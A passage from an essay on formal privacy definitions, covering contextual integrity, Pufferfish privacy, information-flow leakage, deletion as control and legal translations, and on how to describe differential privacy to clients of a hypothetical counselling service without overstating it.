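Under the theory of contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting where they shared it. A full description of a flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition for passing the information on. In *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Benthall and Cummings (2024) give the example of a family doctor who may send a patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral.

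At the counselling service, a norm might let a counsellor pass a client's account of abuse to a supervisor who checks the quality of the counselling. Passing the same account to the client's mother would break the norm. The analyst who reads the client's file out of curiosity also breaks a norm, because he may open files only to count cases. On this theory, he has violated her privacy even if she never finds out, and no value of ε could show that violation.

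Norms can require information to flow as well as forbid it. Benthall and Cummings point out that contextual integrity is also violated when patients cannot talk to their doctors about their health. The theory can therefore account for the woman who never calls the service because she is afraid of the file.

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed such norms in temporal logic, which has symbols for "earlier" and "later". A norm for the service might be

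share(counsellor, supervisor, woman's history) → EARLIER agree(woman)

Under this rule, a counsellor may share the woman's history with a supervisor only if the woman has already agreed. A program can check the rule against a log of who sent what to whom. Barth and colleagues distinguish positive norms, which allow a flow under some condition, from negative norms like this one, which forbid a flow unless some condition holds. A flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm.

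Parts of some laws fit this form well. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American law, requires banks to notify customers if they share non-public information with unaffiliated companies, but lets them give notice before or after sharing it. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* breaks this clause down into the five parameters. A program can't determine at the moment of sharing whether the bank will notify the customer later, but it can keep the duty on a list until the bank does.

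The logic can show that a flow follows a norm, but not that the norm is good. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) proposed finding norms by asking many people what they expect and turning the majority's answers into rules that a program can check. If most people in the woman's town think a mother should know when her daughter has been abused, the rules would allow the counsellor to tell the mother.

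Nissenbaum's full theory does allow people to challenge a norm. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, describes a two-step test for new technologies. The first step is to find a familiar setting that resembles the new one and check whether the new flow of information follows that setting's norms. Nissenbaum, for example, once compared search engines to public libraries. If the flow breaks those norms, the second step is to ask whether it still serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral and political values.

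Both steps leave room for disagreement. Suppose an outside company runs an online chat for the counselling service. The woman could compare the chat to a private room, while the company could compare it to a shop where staff keep notes on customers. Diamantis cites the sociologist James Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same facts. Diamantis predicts that in court the uncertainty would favour companies, because they have more money and experience than the people who sue them. This prediction is untested because no court has adopted the theory as its legal standard, but unclear standards do usually help the side that can spend more on legal arguments.

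Researchers also tend to skip the second step. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) found in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that quantitative studies of how people interact with computers mostly identify which information flows people find appropriate, and rarely use the rest of the theory to evaluate those flows.

### Putting ε into a norm

The original theory has trouble with statistics because it describes flows of complete facts about one person, while the service's annual report contains noisy facts about hundreds. Benthall and Cummings therefore add a sixth parameter, the transmission property, which describes what a computation does to the information as it flows. For example, "with differential privacy at ε = 0.1" is a transmission property, whereas "with the client's consent" is a transmission principle.

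They apply this to the US census. The law requires the Census Bureau to publish figures for drawing electoral districts, but forbids it to publish anything that identifies a person. Under the five original parameters, tables protected by swapping households look the same as tables protected by differential privacy. The sixth parameter distinguishes the two methods. It also distinguishes between values of ε, since a flow may be appropriate at ε = 1 and inappropriate at ε = 20.

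Benthall and Cummings don't say which method the Bureau should have used, and they leave the right values of ε to future work. They say it is widely agreed that differential privacy meets the ban on identification when ε is reasonably small. But the Bureau's total ε for the redistricting data was 19.61, so that agreement doesn't establish that the Bureau met the ban.

They acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that few people understand differential privacy well enough to have expectations about it. Clients of the counselling service may have firm views about whether a funder should see their files, but they are unlikely to have any about whether it should see counts at ε = 0.1 or ε = 1. The service therefore has no existing norm to look up.

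### Secrets that several people have in common

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala developed Pufferfish privacy as a generalisation of differential privacy. It needs three inputs: a set of possible secrets, a list of pairs of secrets that attackers should not be able to tell apart, and a set of beliefs that attackers might hold about the data. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) explains that each belief is a probability distribution that could plausibly have produced the data. For every listed pair of secrets s and t, every belief θ under which both are possible, and every output w, the definition with δ = 0 requires

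Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = w | t, θ]

Unlike in differential privacy, the dataset X is random here as well as the mechanism, because the attacker doesn't know X. Seeing the output can still multiply the attacker's odds on s against t by at most e^ε.

The beliefs greatly affect the amount of noise. For example, suppose the women's refuge with 40 residents wants to publish, at ε = 0.5, how many have flu. Each resident's pair of secrets is "she has flu" and "she doesn't".

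| What the attacker believes | Average error of the count |
|---|---|
| Residents catch flu independently | 2 |
| There are two residents to a room, and roommates always catch it together | 4 |
| Either everyone has it or nobody does | 80 |

In the second row, one resident's flu moves the count by two, so hiding it takes twice as much noise. In the third row, it moves the count by 40. Ordinary differential privacy corresponds to the first row, which is why its noisy count could reveal whether a resident who had refused a test had flu. Pufferfish can protect her in the third row too, but the count is worthless because its average error is 80.

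Someone therefore has to decide which beliefs are plausible. *On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021) presents this as an advantage, because people who know the subject can set the inputs without being privacy experts. The refuge's manager probably knows better than a statistician how flu spreads there. But if the manager assumes that only roommates infect each other, and a reader knows that the whole building shares a kitchen, the guarantee doesn't cover what that reader can infer.

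Pufferfish can also hide facts about a group. According to *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), one special case protects statistical properties of a whole dataset. Suppose the counselling service has 60 clients and wants to hide whether 20 of them or only 6 come from a small immigrant community. It could list those two possibilities as a pair and add noise to its other figures based on how much they reveal about the community's share. Hiding the share would address a complaint that differential privacy does not. However, the women in the community may disagree about whether to hide it, and the definition works equally well no matter who writes the list.

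The list can't include everything. *Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) notes that protecting almost every possible fact about the data could severely damage its usefulness.

Two releases that each satisfy Pufferfish can also fail to protect someone when combined. Suppose an attacker thinks the woman's case number is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever happened to her. The service first publishes whether her case "matches", meaning either that her partner hurt her and the number is odd, or that he didn't and it is even. Later it publishes the case number. The attacker learns nothing about her partner from either release alone, so each satisfies the definition at ε = 0 for that attacker. But the attacker can work out from the two together whether her partner hurt her. The first release alone would violate differential privacy, because it depends on her record and has no randomness.

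### Weighing what an attacker learns

Someone who steals a client's file may learn her phone number, which she gives to many people, or her history, which she has told to one. Quantitative information flow is a field of computer science that measures how much an attacker gains by observing a system. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, made the measure depend on what the attacker wants. A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's gain from action w when the truth is x. If π(x) is the probability that he gives to x beforehand, the most he can expect to gain is

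max over w of Σ π(x) · g(w, x)

where the sum runs over all possible truths. After seeing an output y he can pick the best action for that output, so his expected gain becomes

Σ over y of [max over w of Σ π(x) · Pr[y | x] · g(w, x)]

The leakage is the second figure divided by the first.

Suppose a thief posts clients' two-coin answers online with their names. Two people look up the woman, and both start with a 10% suspicion that a partner has hurt her. The first is a gossip who gains 1 for guessing correctly. Before seeing her answer, he guesses "no" and has a 90% chance of being right. Even a "Yes" raises his suspicion only to 25%, so he still guesses "no". His expected gain stays at 0.9, so the leakage is 1, which means the answer didn't help him.

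The second is a landlord who gains 1 from accepting her as a tenant. Turning her away gains him 9 if a partner has hurt her and nothing otherwise. Before he sees her answer, turning her away would gain him 0.9 on average, so he would accept her. After a "Yes", which comes up 30% of the time, the chance that a partner has hurt her is 25%. Turning her away then gains him 2.25 on average, so he does. His expected gain with the answer is 0.3 × 2.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.375, so the leakage is 1.375. The coins and ε are the same in both cases, but only the landlord acts differently because of her answer.

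The service may care more about what a stalking victim loses than about what her stalker gains, because his satisfaction is a poor measure of her fear. In *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider assign each piece of information a "worth", which can represent either the benefit to an attacker or the damage from disclosure. In their example, a bank customer's PIN and phone number are both ten digits long, but the PIN is worth far more.

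The worth of a piece of information can be partly a matter of fact. Alvim and colleagues suggest that if postcode, date of birth and gender together reveal someone's identity with 60% probability, the three should be worth at least 60% as much as the identity. Researchers can check that probability by experiment, but somebody has to decide what the identity is worth.

They also require that a set of facts is never worth less than any part of it. This is reasonable for an attacker, who can ignore facts he doesn't need. It can fail for the woman's losses, because some of the facts could do more damage than all of them together. If her mother learned only that she had gone to a counselling service without telling the family, the mother might feel rejected. If the mother also learned that her daughter had kept quiet to spare her, the two might stay close.

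Worths and gains don't have to be in money, but they put every outcome on one numerical scale, which is a problem for a woman who can't compare losing her mother's trust with losing her job. Two results avoid this problem because they hold for every gain function, provided that no gain is negative. The first limits how many times larger an attacker's expected gain can become once he sees the output. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate this limit by finding the highest probability that any truth gives each possible output, then adding up these probabilities. For the two coins, the limit is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, so no attacker's expected gain can rise by more than half, whatever he wants and whatever he believed beforehand.

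The second result gives a way to rank mechanisms without weighing harms. Suppose the service throws away half of the two-coin answers at random before anyone sees them. ε is still ln 3, because a surviving "Yes" is as revealing as before. But no attacker learns more than he would have from the full set, and the limit on his gain falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The service can call the new method more private without deciding whether the gossip or the landlord does more harm.

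Gonze and colleagues compared seven widely used methods for the local model in this way. Some that earlier researchers had called optimal were strictly worse than others. Some pairs could not be ranked, because each method leaked more information than the other to some attackers. Choosing between those methods requires deciding which attackers matter most.

### Control after the data has gone out

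European law gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data in some circumstances. Erasure is easy to define for a file in a cabinet, but harder to define for a total or a trained model that depends on thousands of files. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) define deletion as a form of control over data rather than secrecy.

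They contrast it with an earlier definition by Garg and colleagues, which requires that nobody else can tell whether a person asked for deletion or never used the service. That would suit the counselling files, but it rules out a message board for clients, because other people read the posts. Another earlier definition is too permissive, because it lets an organisation keep anything that somebody else has already seen. The board could keep the woman's posts for ever once one person had read them.

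Under deletion as control, a service may use a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, nothing the service holds may depend on her data, except through what the data has already led other people to do. For example, if another user has copied and reposted her post, the service may keep the copy but must delete the original.

The formal version compares what really happened with an imaginary run in which she never contacted the service and everyone else sent the same messages. The service complies if what it still holds can be explained without her. More precisely, there must be an alternative set of random choices that, except with probability δ, would have left the service in the same state in the imaginary run. Those choices must also be almost as likely as the real ones, in the same (ε, δ) sense as in differential privacy.

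For example, suppose the service publishes a noisy count of its clients. The true number is 42 with the woman included, the noise is +2, and the published count is 44. The service then destroys everything except that count. When she asks for deletion, the service can point out that 41 clients and noise of +3 would also have given 44. At ε = 0.1 that noise is about 90% as likely as the real noise, so the service can comply by doing nothing.

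Cohen and colleagues prove that differential privacy can provide deletion as control for trained models too, as long as the organisation deletes the training data. Machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen the deleted records, is stricter in one respect. If all 1,000 people whose records went into a model ask for deletion, unlearning requires the organisation to replace it with a model that performs about as badly as one trained on no data. Deletion as control lets the organisation keep using the original model because each person had almost no influence on it, even though everything it learned came from their combined records.

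This definition covers what the service still holds after the woman changes her mind, which the guarantee for a published report does not. It doesn't cover what happens before then. If the analyst reads her file in June and the service deletes everything in July, the definition is still satisfied. Cohen and colleagues chose to allow this because a stricter rule would forbid message boards, and they say that deletion as control should not be the only test when people need more protection. Someone still has to decide whether a counselling file needs that extra protection.

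### From legal words to mathematics

Laws supply some of these judgements, but seldom in a form that mathematicians can use. In *Is privacy privacy?*, Nissim and Wood (2018) argue that researchers should systematically work out how normative concepts of privacy, such as those in law and ethics, correspond to technical ones. Because technical concepts are precise and rigid while normative ones leave room for interpretation, a method can satisfy a technical definition exactly and still miss what the law was meant to protect.

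US law requires the Census Bureau to protect businesses as well as people. Differential privacy can hide one employee's record while revealing quite precisely how many people a firm employs, so a version for business statistics needs extra conditions. The law would also be too strict if its ban on publishing data that identifies anyone forbade any leakage at all, because the Bureau could then publish no statistics.

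Nissim, Wood and others tried to translate FERPA, the American law on student records, fully into mathematical terms. Its definition of identifying information describes a possible attacker and what he might know. They turned this description into a model and showed that differential privacy meets the model's requirements. Wherever the law was ambiguous, they chose the stricter reading, so they did not have to decide what each vague phrase meant. This approach works only if a useful method can meet the strict reading, and it was hard to repeat for the census law, which doesn't describe an attacker.

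Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim made a similar translation in 2020 for "singling out", a term the GDPR uses to explain when a person is identifiable. In their version, an attacker sees what an organisation has published and writes a description, such as "born on 30 April". He isolates someone if the description fits exactly one record. This can happen by luck. Among 365 people with random birthdays, exactly one has that birthday about 37% of the time. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that a blind guess would almost never isolate anyone. They proved that differential privacy prevents this kind of singling out and that common forms of k-anonymity do not.

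Translating "singling out" into a formal definition made the legal argument more precise. A company that claims its k-anonymous data prevents singling out now has to explain how its meaning of the term differs from the formal one. But the proof can't show that singling out is the right thing to prevent. A landlord who rejects every applicant with two recent moves, for example, can harm those applicants without singling anyone out.

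### Who answers for the inputs?

These definitions depend on someone's judgement about what to protect, and the mathematics does not improve that judgement. If the counselling service uses Pufferfish but lists only one kind of secret, whether a client drinks tea, it can publish exact counts of abuse and still prove that it meets the definition, provided that tea-drinking is unrelated to abuse. A company could likewise write a norm that lets its managers read everything, and use temporal logic to show that they never broke it.

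Differential privacy also requires judgements. Bailie (2025), in *Topics in Privacy, Data Privacy and Differential Privacy*, identifies five choices behind any version of it, which amount to who, where, what, how and how much. One is the unit of protection, such as a client or a single counselling session. The standard definition leaves fewer choices open than Pufferfish does, so an organisation has fewer ways to leave out the secret that matters. But the organisation also can't adapt the definition when a client says which secret matters to her.

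Writing the judgement down makes its mistakes easier to find. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) describes Pufferfish as a way to "explicitly codify what privacy means". If the service published its list of secrets, a former client could see that it included tea but not abuse. She would have more trouble finding the same mistake in a promise to respect her dignity.

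### Can a formal definition contain meaning?

An optimist about formal methods might say that any harm someone can describe can also be modelled. A sceptic might answer that dignity and felt loss depend on what information means to people and on their relationships, which a property of an algorithm can't capture.

The sceptic is right about some wrongs, such as breaking a promise to leave someone's record out. Suppose two services with the same files and the same software both include the woman's record, one with her permission and the other after promising to leave her out. Any property of the software alone holds for both services or for neither, so it cannot distinguish the broken promise from the permitted use.

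However, an algorithm can make a loss less likely without representing what the loss means. The guarantee limits the chance that the report will cause the woman grief, whatever that grief means to her. The sceptic's argument therefore applies only to losses that don't depend on the output, such as the broken promise or her unease that the file exists.

The optimist can account for the promise by modelling more than the software. In contextual integrity, the first service satisfies a transmission principle and the second violates it. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2019) extended a formal model of contexts to include values from outside a context, so that it could represent ethical duties as well as goals. In an update, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) reported progress on how a context's purpose can justify its norms, but said that how people determine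 those purposes needs more work.

The sceptic can then ask what the symbols stand for. The rule about the supervisor contains agree(woman), which the program treats as true if the log has an entry for it. Someone has to decide whether a signature counts as agreement if she thought she would lose the counselling if she refused. Someone also has to classify the information itself. Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, says that the parameters range over categories that have meaning in their context. A pair of GPS coordinates belongs to no such category until somebody knows that it marks a refuge.

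This is a real limit, but it applies to every written rule, not only to mathematical definitions. A court also has to decide what counts as agreement. But a judge can reconsider the meaning when an unexpected case comes up, while a program applies the meaning someone chose beforehand.

Relationships are harder for the optimist to model. Suppose a counsellor tries to email the woman's history to her mother and the software blocks the message. No information has flowed, so the counsellor has broken no norm about information flows. If the woman found out, she would still feel betrayed, because she had relied on the counsellor's loyalty. The optimist can add attempted disclosures to the model, then motives, and can probably extend it to cover every further example.

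But each addition comes only after somebody has described the harm, and people often can't do that in advance. For example, a rigorous formal definition built on the lawyers' list of privacy harms could still miss the loss of psychological safety that Chapman and colleagues found in half of their reports.

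## How can the guarantee be described without overstating it?

Whichever definition the counselling service adopts, its clients will probably hear about it in a few sentences on a form or from a counsellor. They can't check the mathematics, so what they expect depends on the wording. Researchers have tested many wordings, and most lead people to expect protection they won't get.

### What people expect

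For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers. Most did not indicate whether the organisation would see people's raw data. The researchers sorted all 76 into six themes and chose or wrote one description for each. One called differential privacy "the gold standard in data privacy and protection", another named Apple and Uber as users, and a third included a promise that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset".

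They then surveyed American online workers. Each person imagined that a campaign for open salaries wanted their pay details or a medical charity wanted their health records. In the first survey, 1,216 people picked the possible leaks they would want to know about before deciding. In the second, 1,208 people read one of the six descriptions, or none, and judged which leaks could happen. The last column of the table shows how much the "almost no risk" description raised the odds that someone thought a leak could not happen.

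| Who might learn the data | People who wanted to know | Does the central model limit this? | Change in the odds of thinking it could not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | 60% | No | × 2.3 |
| The organisation that collects it | 55% | No | × 1.4 (not significant) |
| Hackers | 52% | No | × 2.6 |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 44% | No | × 2.5 |
| Readers of published graphs | 41% | Yes | × 2.4 |
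| Police with a court order | 40% | No | × 1.9 |

The central model limits only what readers of the graphs can learn, which was one of the leaks that worried people least. The "almost no risk" description reassured people about the graphs, but also about hackers, analysts and the police. The description that mentioned Apple and Uber did worse, because it had no clear effect on what people believed about the graphs and made them more confident that hackers and analysts could not see their data, which is false in the central model.

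In the local model most of this confidence would be justified, because the organisation never holds the true answers. A description that is accurate for Apple's phones, which use the local model, can therefore mislead a client whose counselling service does hold them. Naming the model is not always enough either. Uber used the central model to stop its own analysts from stalking customers, so they saw less than analysts usually do. A client needs to know how her own service handles her answers.

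### Do descriptions persuade people to share?

None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the descriptions often reassured people about leaks that had not worried them. Their first survey gives this some support. Among people concerned about hackers, the odds of sharing were three times as high when they read that there was no risk of a hack as when they read that the risk was high. Among people concerned about published graphs, the stated risk made no clear difference, so the one risk that the central model reduces seems to have little influence on the decision to share.

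Xiong, Wang and colleagues did find an increase in an earlier set of experiments, reported in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020). They asked people to imagine installing a health app and to decide which of 14 facts about themselves its server could use. People who read about differential privacy were more willing to share sensitive facts, such as substance use, than people who read only about the benefits of sharing. But they quizzed the first group on the description, showed it again to anyone who got the question wrong, and dropped those who still got it wrong at the end. They gave no such quiz to people who had read no description, so part of the increase may come from comparing careful readers with a group that had not been screened for careful reading.

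A privacy tool unrelated to differential privacy also had no clear effect. Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, asked 1,250 Americans whether they would sell their archives from the social network X. Some of them read about a program that would remove sensitive data on their own computer before they uploaded anything. This did not significantly change their willingness to sell. Alizadeh and Gilardi see this as an example of people saying they care about privacy but not acting on it. But the program may not have addressed people's concerns. Of those who refused to sell, 66% were concerned about who would use the data and 64% about what the study was for, and removing sensitive posts would not resolve either concern.

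These results bear on the fear of privacy theatre, a show of protection with little behind it. Cummings and Sarathy warn that an organisation whose business conflicts with privacy could use differential privacy this way, for example to dismiss complaints about consent that can't be put in technical terms. Such a show doesn't seem to work very well at getting people to share more data. But it may leave people who would have shared anyway with false beliefs about hackers, and it may be meant more for regulators and journalists than for the people whose data is used.

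These studies recorded what people believed, whether they trusted the organisation, and whether they would share or sell their data, but none measured felt loss. Trust was the closest measure. In the first of the health-app experiments, 65.3% of people who read about differential privacy in the central model expressed trust, compared with 50.5% of those who read only about benefits. However, a woman can trust the counselling service and still hate being in its table. The studies were also poorly suited to detecting such a loss, because no participant handed over any records. The health-app participants only imagined doing so, and Alizadeh and Gilardi told people at the end that they would not collect the archives. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether a good explanation makes anyone feel less exposed.

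### Saying who can see the data

People understand differential privacy much better when a description spells out the consequences. In their last experiment, Xiong and colleagues gave 540 people different descriptions and asked what various parties could learn. When asked about an attacker who breaks into the company's database, 19% of those who read only a definition of the central model answered correctly, compared with 87% of those who read a version warning that such a break-in could leak their information.

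But only 41% of the people who read the warning answered correctly about the company's own employees, whom it did not mention. Among people who read another version, which followed the data from one party to the next without mentioning break-ins, 48% answered correctly about employees and 51% about attackers. A hacker and an employee would be reading the same files, but many people evidently did not work out one answer from the other, so a notice has to name both.

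Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a label in *Models Matter*. They first showed 24 people metaphors, diagrams and tables. The diagrams confused most of those who saw them. Two of the four people who saw a diagram of the central model thought its "privacy barrier" would stop hackers, although the diagram showed the hackers on the same side of the barrier as the files. Another person read the diagram correctly and found the arrangement "backwards", since the barrier blocked people reading the reports rather than people trying to steal the data.

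The tables did better. The final label lists five groups and shows whether each might see the person's information: readers of charts, hackers, police with a court order, employees, and partner organisations. In a survey of 698 people, those who saw the label answered about one more of the five questions correctly than those who read Xiong and colleagues' warning text. Smart and colleagues admit that they were "teaching to the test", because the questions were about the same five groups, but this seems fair if those are the facts people need.

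Their survey also shows that people saying they understand is weak evidence that they do. Among people who read about the central model, those who thought they understood the description well did no better on the questions than those who didn't. Adding a comparison of the noise to a disguise and a line on how the method works made people feel that they understood more but did not significantly improve their answers. A counsellor would therefore learn more by asking a client to name the people who can read her file than by asking "Is that clear?"

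The label's own weakness is that it treats protection as all or nothing. According to the label, anyone on the protected side "will not be able to see your information", whatever the value of ε. Smart and colleagues assumed a small ε for simplicity, but a hacker who steals a client's two-coin answer still has some evidence of the truth. One of their interviewees objected to a lock symbol for a similar reason, saying that information released in a report is "not completely locked".

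### Putting ε into words

Telling a client that ε is 0.1 will not help her unless someone explains what that means. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues tried several ways of explaining ε in terms of risk. Smart and colleagues report that people in that study became more willing to share data as ε fell. This is encouraging because it suggests that people respond sensibly to ε once it is explained to them.

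One kind of translation compares what might happen with and without a person's record. *To share or not to share* (2023), a study of the risks people would accept at different values of ε, expresses those risks as natural frequencies, meaning counts of cases instead of percentages. For the counselling client at ε = 0.1, the chance that her family finds out might be 10 in 10,000 if the service leaves her out, and at most about 11 in 10,000 if it counts her. "Up to 10.5% more likely" describes the same limit, but it may sound worse and it omits how likely the harm is in the first place. Cummings and Sarathy point out that differential privacy is about relative risk, while people may care more about absolute risk. A client whose mother already half suspects therefore needs an example with a starting risk closer to her own.

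Another translation describes what an attacker comes to believe. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that asks its staff whether they feel supported by their manager, and gives the manager a noisy count of the answers. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee said no. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the count can move that belief only to somewhere between about 48% and 52%. Whatever the manager believed at the start, the largest possible change is

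(e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1)

which is 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it is 24 points, from a suspicion of 38% to one of 62%. If δ is one in ten million instead of zero, the 48% to 52% range still holds with at least 99% probability.

Kazan and colleagues suggest telling the staff that the manager's estimate is unlikely to change by more than 2%. Staff could easily misread this. Some will take it to mean 2% of the original estimate. The calculation also assumes a manager who already knows how everyone else answered, and a manager who doesn't could learn far more. Suppose there are 400 employees and the noisy count shows that about 380 feel unsupported. A manager who had put the chance at 50% for each of them will now put it at about 95%. That doesn't break the guarantee, because the count would have been almost the same without any one employee's answer. But an employee who had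 been told that the estimate would barely change could reasonably feel deceived.

Kazan and colleagues discuss this difficulty, and assume a knowledgeable attacker to separate what he learns from one person's record from what he learns about people in general. The assumption works well in a proof but is risky in a notice, because readers won't know about it. The comparison with and without the woman's record avoids the problem, because it involves no promise about how much her family will learn from the report as a whole.

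Franzen and colleagues, cited in *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025), found that numerical explanations of risk can improve understanding, but that people who struggle with numbers often can't follow them fully. Even a tutorial may not be enough. *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a study in which 100 people worked through an introduction to differential privacy and the effect of ε, and 56 of them passed the quiz that followed. A counsellor could start with a list of who can read a file, since understanding it takes no arithmetic.

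The word "noise" can also confuse people. When Xiong and colleagues asked participants to highlight what they found hard to understand, they highlighted "noise" and "random" most often. Others may understand the idea but dislike it. Xiong and colleagues describe a study by Bullek and colleagues in which participants could choose how strongly to randomise their answer to a very sensitive question. Three quarters chose the strongest protection, but 20% chose the weakest, mostly because they wanted to answer truthfully. A client with two coins might feel that the service is asking her to lie about her own abuse, unless someone explains that the service expects false answers and corrects for them.

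### Labels and registries for experts

Most clients will never ask about δ, but someone advising them might. Dibia and colleagues interviewed twelve experts about what a standard label for differential privacy should contain. The experts agreed that it should give ε, δ and the unit of protection, but they agreed less about which values are normal and left open how to explain any of this to the public. The label is for people with technical training, who also need the help. Dibia and colleagues mention a data release in which an unclear statement about the unit of protection led specialists to think the guarantee was weaker than the publishers had claimed.

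In 2016 Dwork and colleagues interviewed people from seven organisations that used differential privacy, and proposed a public register of the values of ε that organisations choose. Several registers and lists now exist, including OpenDP's and the one on Ted's blog. A counselling client is unlikely to consult them, but a journalist or a women's charity could check whether ε was 0.1 or 12 and tell her what they thought of it. According to Dibia and colleagues, the OpenDP register sometimes puts the unit of protection under a field such as "scope" without identifying it as the unit, so the entries are not always clear.

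Publishing these details doesn't ensure that readers will interpret them correctly. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen experienced data analysts two versions of Wikipedia's page views by country, one rounded and one differentially private, with documentation for each. Several concluded that the differentially private figures must protect people less because they were more useful, even though the rounded figures come with no provable guarantee. A service that advertises the accuracy of its noisy counts could mislead its clients in the same way.

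### Claims that go too far

"Your data is anonymous" is false if the service keeps files with names on them. It may fairly describe the published count, but a client will probably think it covers everything she has said. The word "anonymous" also suggests the wrong method. One of Smart and colleagues' interviewees thought differential privacy meant leaving out the patient's name, social security number and date of birth. That is the older method, which failed to protect the governor's hospital records.

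If ε is small, it is accurate to say that the report will look almost the same whether or not it includes a particular client. The claim that "no one can learn anything about you" is false for any useful statistic, as Dwork proved. NIST's vendor, who calls re-identification "impossible", also overstates the guarantee, because small differences can remain.

"We use differential privacy" can describe a strong guarantee, such as ε = 0.1, or a very weak one, such as ε = 12. Calling the method a gold standard doesn't help, because the praise applies to the definition and not to the chosen value of ε.

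A small ε can mislead readers if the unit of protection isn't stated. Kazan and colleagues consider an organisation that publishes daily statistics about a subscription service's users, with a guarantee that covers one person for one day. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone subscribes. After a week, the upper limit on that belief rises to 83%, and after a month to 96%. These limits are for an attacker who knows everything about the other subscribers, so a real one would probably learn less. But a subscriber who is told only about the one-day guarantee can't tell how fast it weakens.

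Calling an AI model "private" can also overstate whose data the guarantee covers. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on text from the public internet, including a forum post in which a woman described her abuse under her own name. It then trains the model further on its customers' messages, this time with differential privacy at ε = 1. The guarantee covers the customers' messages but not the forum post, which the model may be able to repeat word for word. If the company advertises the model as differentially private, the claim is true only of the second stage of training, and the woman would be wrong to think it covers her post.

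### The counselling service's notice

A careless notice could fit most of these mistakes into four sentences:

> Your privacy is safe with us. We use differential privacy, the gold standard trusted by companies like Apple. Everything you tell us is anonymous, and nobody can learn anything about you from our reports. There is no risk to you in being counted.

An accurate notice needs more words. This one assumes the service publishes one number a year, with ε = 0.1 for everything it knows about a client.

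> Every December we publish the number of our clients who have been hurt by a partner, and we use it to ask for money for refuges. We would like to count you. Before we publish the number, we change it by a random amount. This limits how much counting you can change the chance of anything that happens because of the report. For example, suppose there is a 10 in 10,000 chance that your family will find out what you told us even if we leave you out. Counting you could raise that to about 11 in 10,000 at most. If the chance is already 20 in 100, it could rise to about 22 in 100. If we count you again next year, the two reports together could raise 10 in 10,000 to about 12. This does not protect your file. Your counsellor, her supervisor and the person who prepares the report can read it, a hacker could steal it, and a court could order us to hand it over. People may also use the report to make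 guesses about women in your situation, whether or not we count you. If you dislike being counted, changing the number does nothing about that. You can say no, and your counselling will stay the same, but we will still have your file. Anyone checking this for you will need these details: central model, one client per yearly report, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.

The limit in the second paragraph covers only what happens because of the report, so the notice has to list separately the people who can read the file. It names the supervisor and the person who prepares the report because so few of Xiong and colleagues' readers worked out on their own what employees could see. The sentence about guesses is for women like the tenant whose landlord noticed her two moves. The last line gives an adviser the information the experts wanted on a label.

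A counsellor should read the notice aloud instead of sending it home, where a former partner or a mother might find it. She should also wait until the client has had some help, so that nobody thinks they must be counted to get an appointment. Nobody has tested this wording, and some clients will not follow the numbers. If the service can try it with a few former clients first, it should ask them who can read the file and what the random change protects, then rewrite the parts they misunderstand.

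### Would honesty put people off?

The funders may object that such a frank notice will scare clients away. The women with the most to fear would be the most likely to refuse, so the count would be too low and the refuge might never get its money.

A label that only lists everyone who might see the data may well put some people off, and adding a sentence or two about how the method works may reassure some of them. None of the explanations that Smart and colleagues tested had a statistically significant effect on willingness to share. But the odds of sharing among people who saw the label alone were only about half the odds among those who read Xiong and colleagues' text, and the margin of error only just included no difference. When the label came with a short account of the method, the odds were slightly higher than with the text, again with a wide margin of error. People who saw this combination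 also expressed more trust.

Smart and colleagues hope that a patient who is afraid of the police will refuse to share her records in the central model, so they do not think the best explanation is the one that persuades the most people. Refusing to be counted would not protect the counselling client in the same way, because her file would still exist and a court could order the service to hand it over. But once she knows this, she can ask her counsellor to keep certain things out of the notes. If she read the careless notice instead, she would believe that everything she said was anonymous and would not know to ask.

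A harder objection is that the careless notice might reassure her more than the accurate one. If felt loss were all that mattered, the service would then have a reason to lie to her. But if she finds out, she loses her trust in the service as well as her peace of mind. Even if she never finds out, she has made decisions about her own history based on something false. On Powell's account of privacy, which rests partly on autonomy, that would wrong her even if she felt fine.

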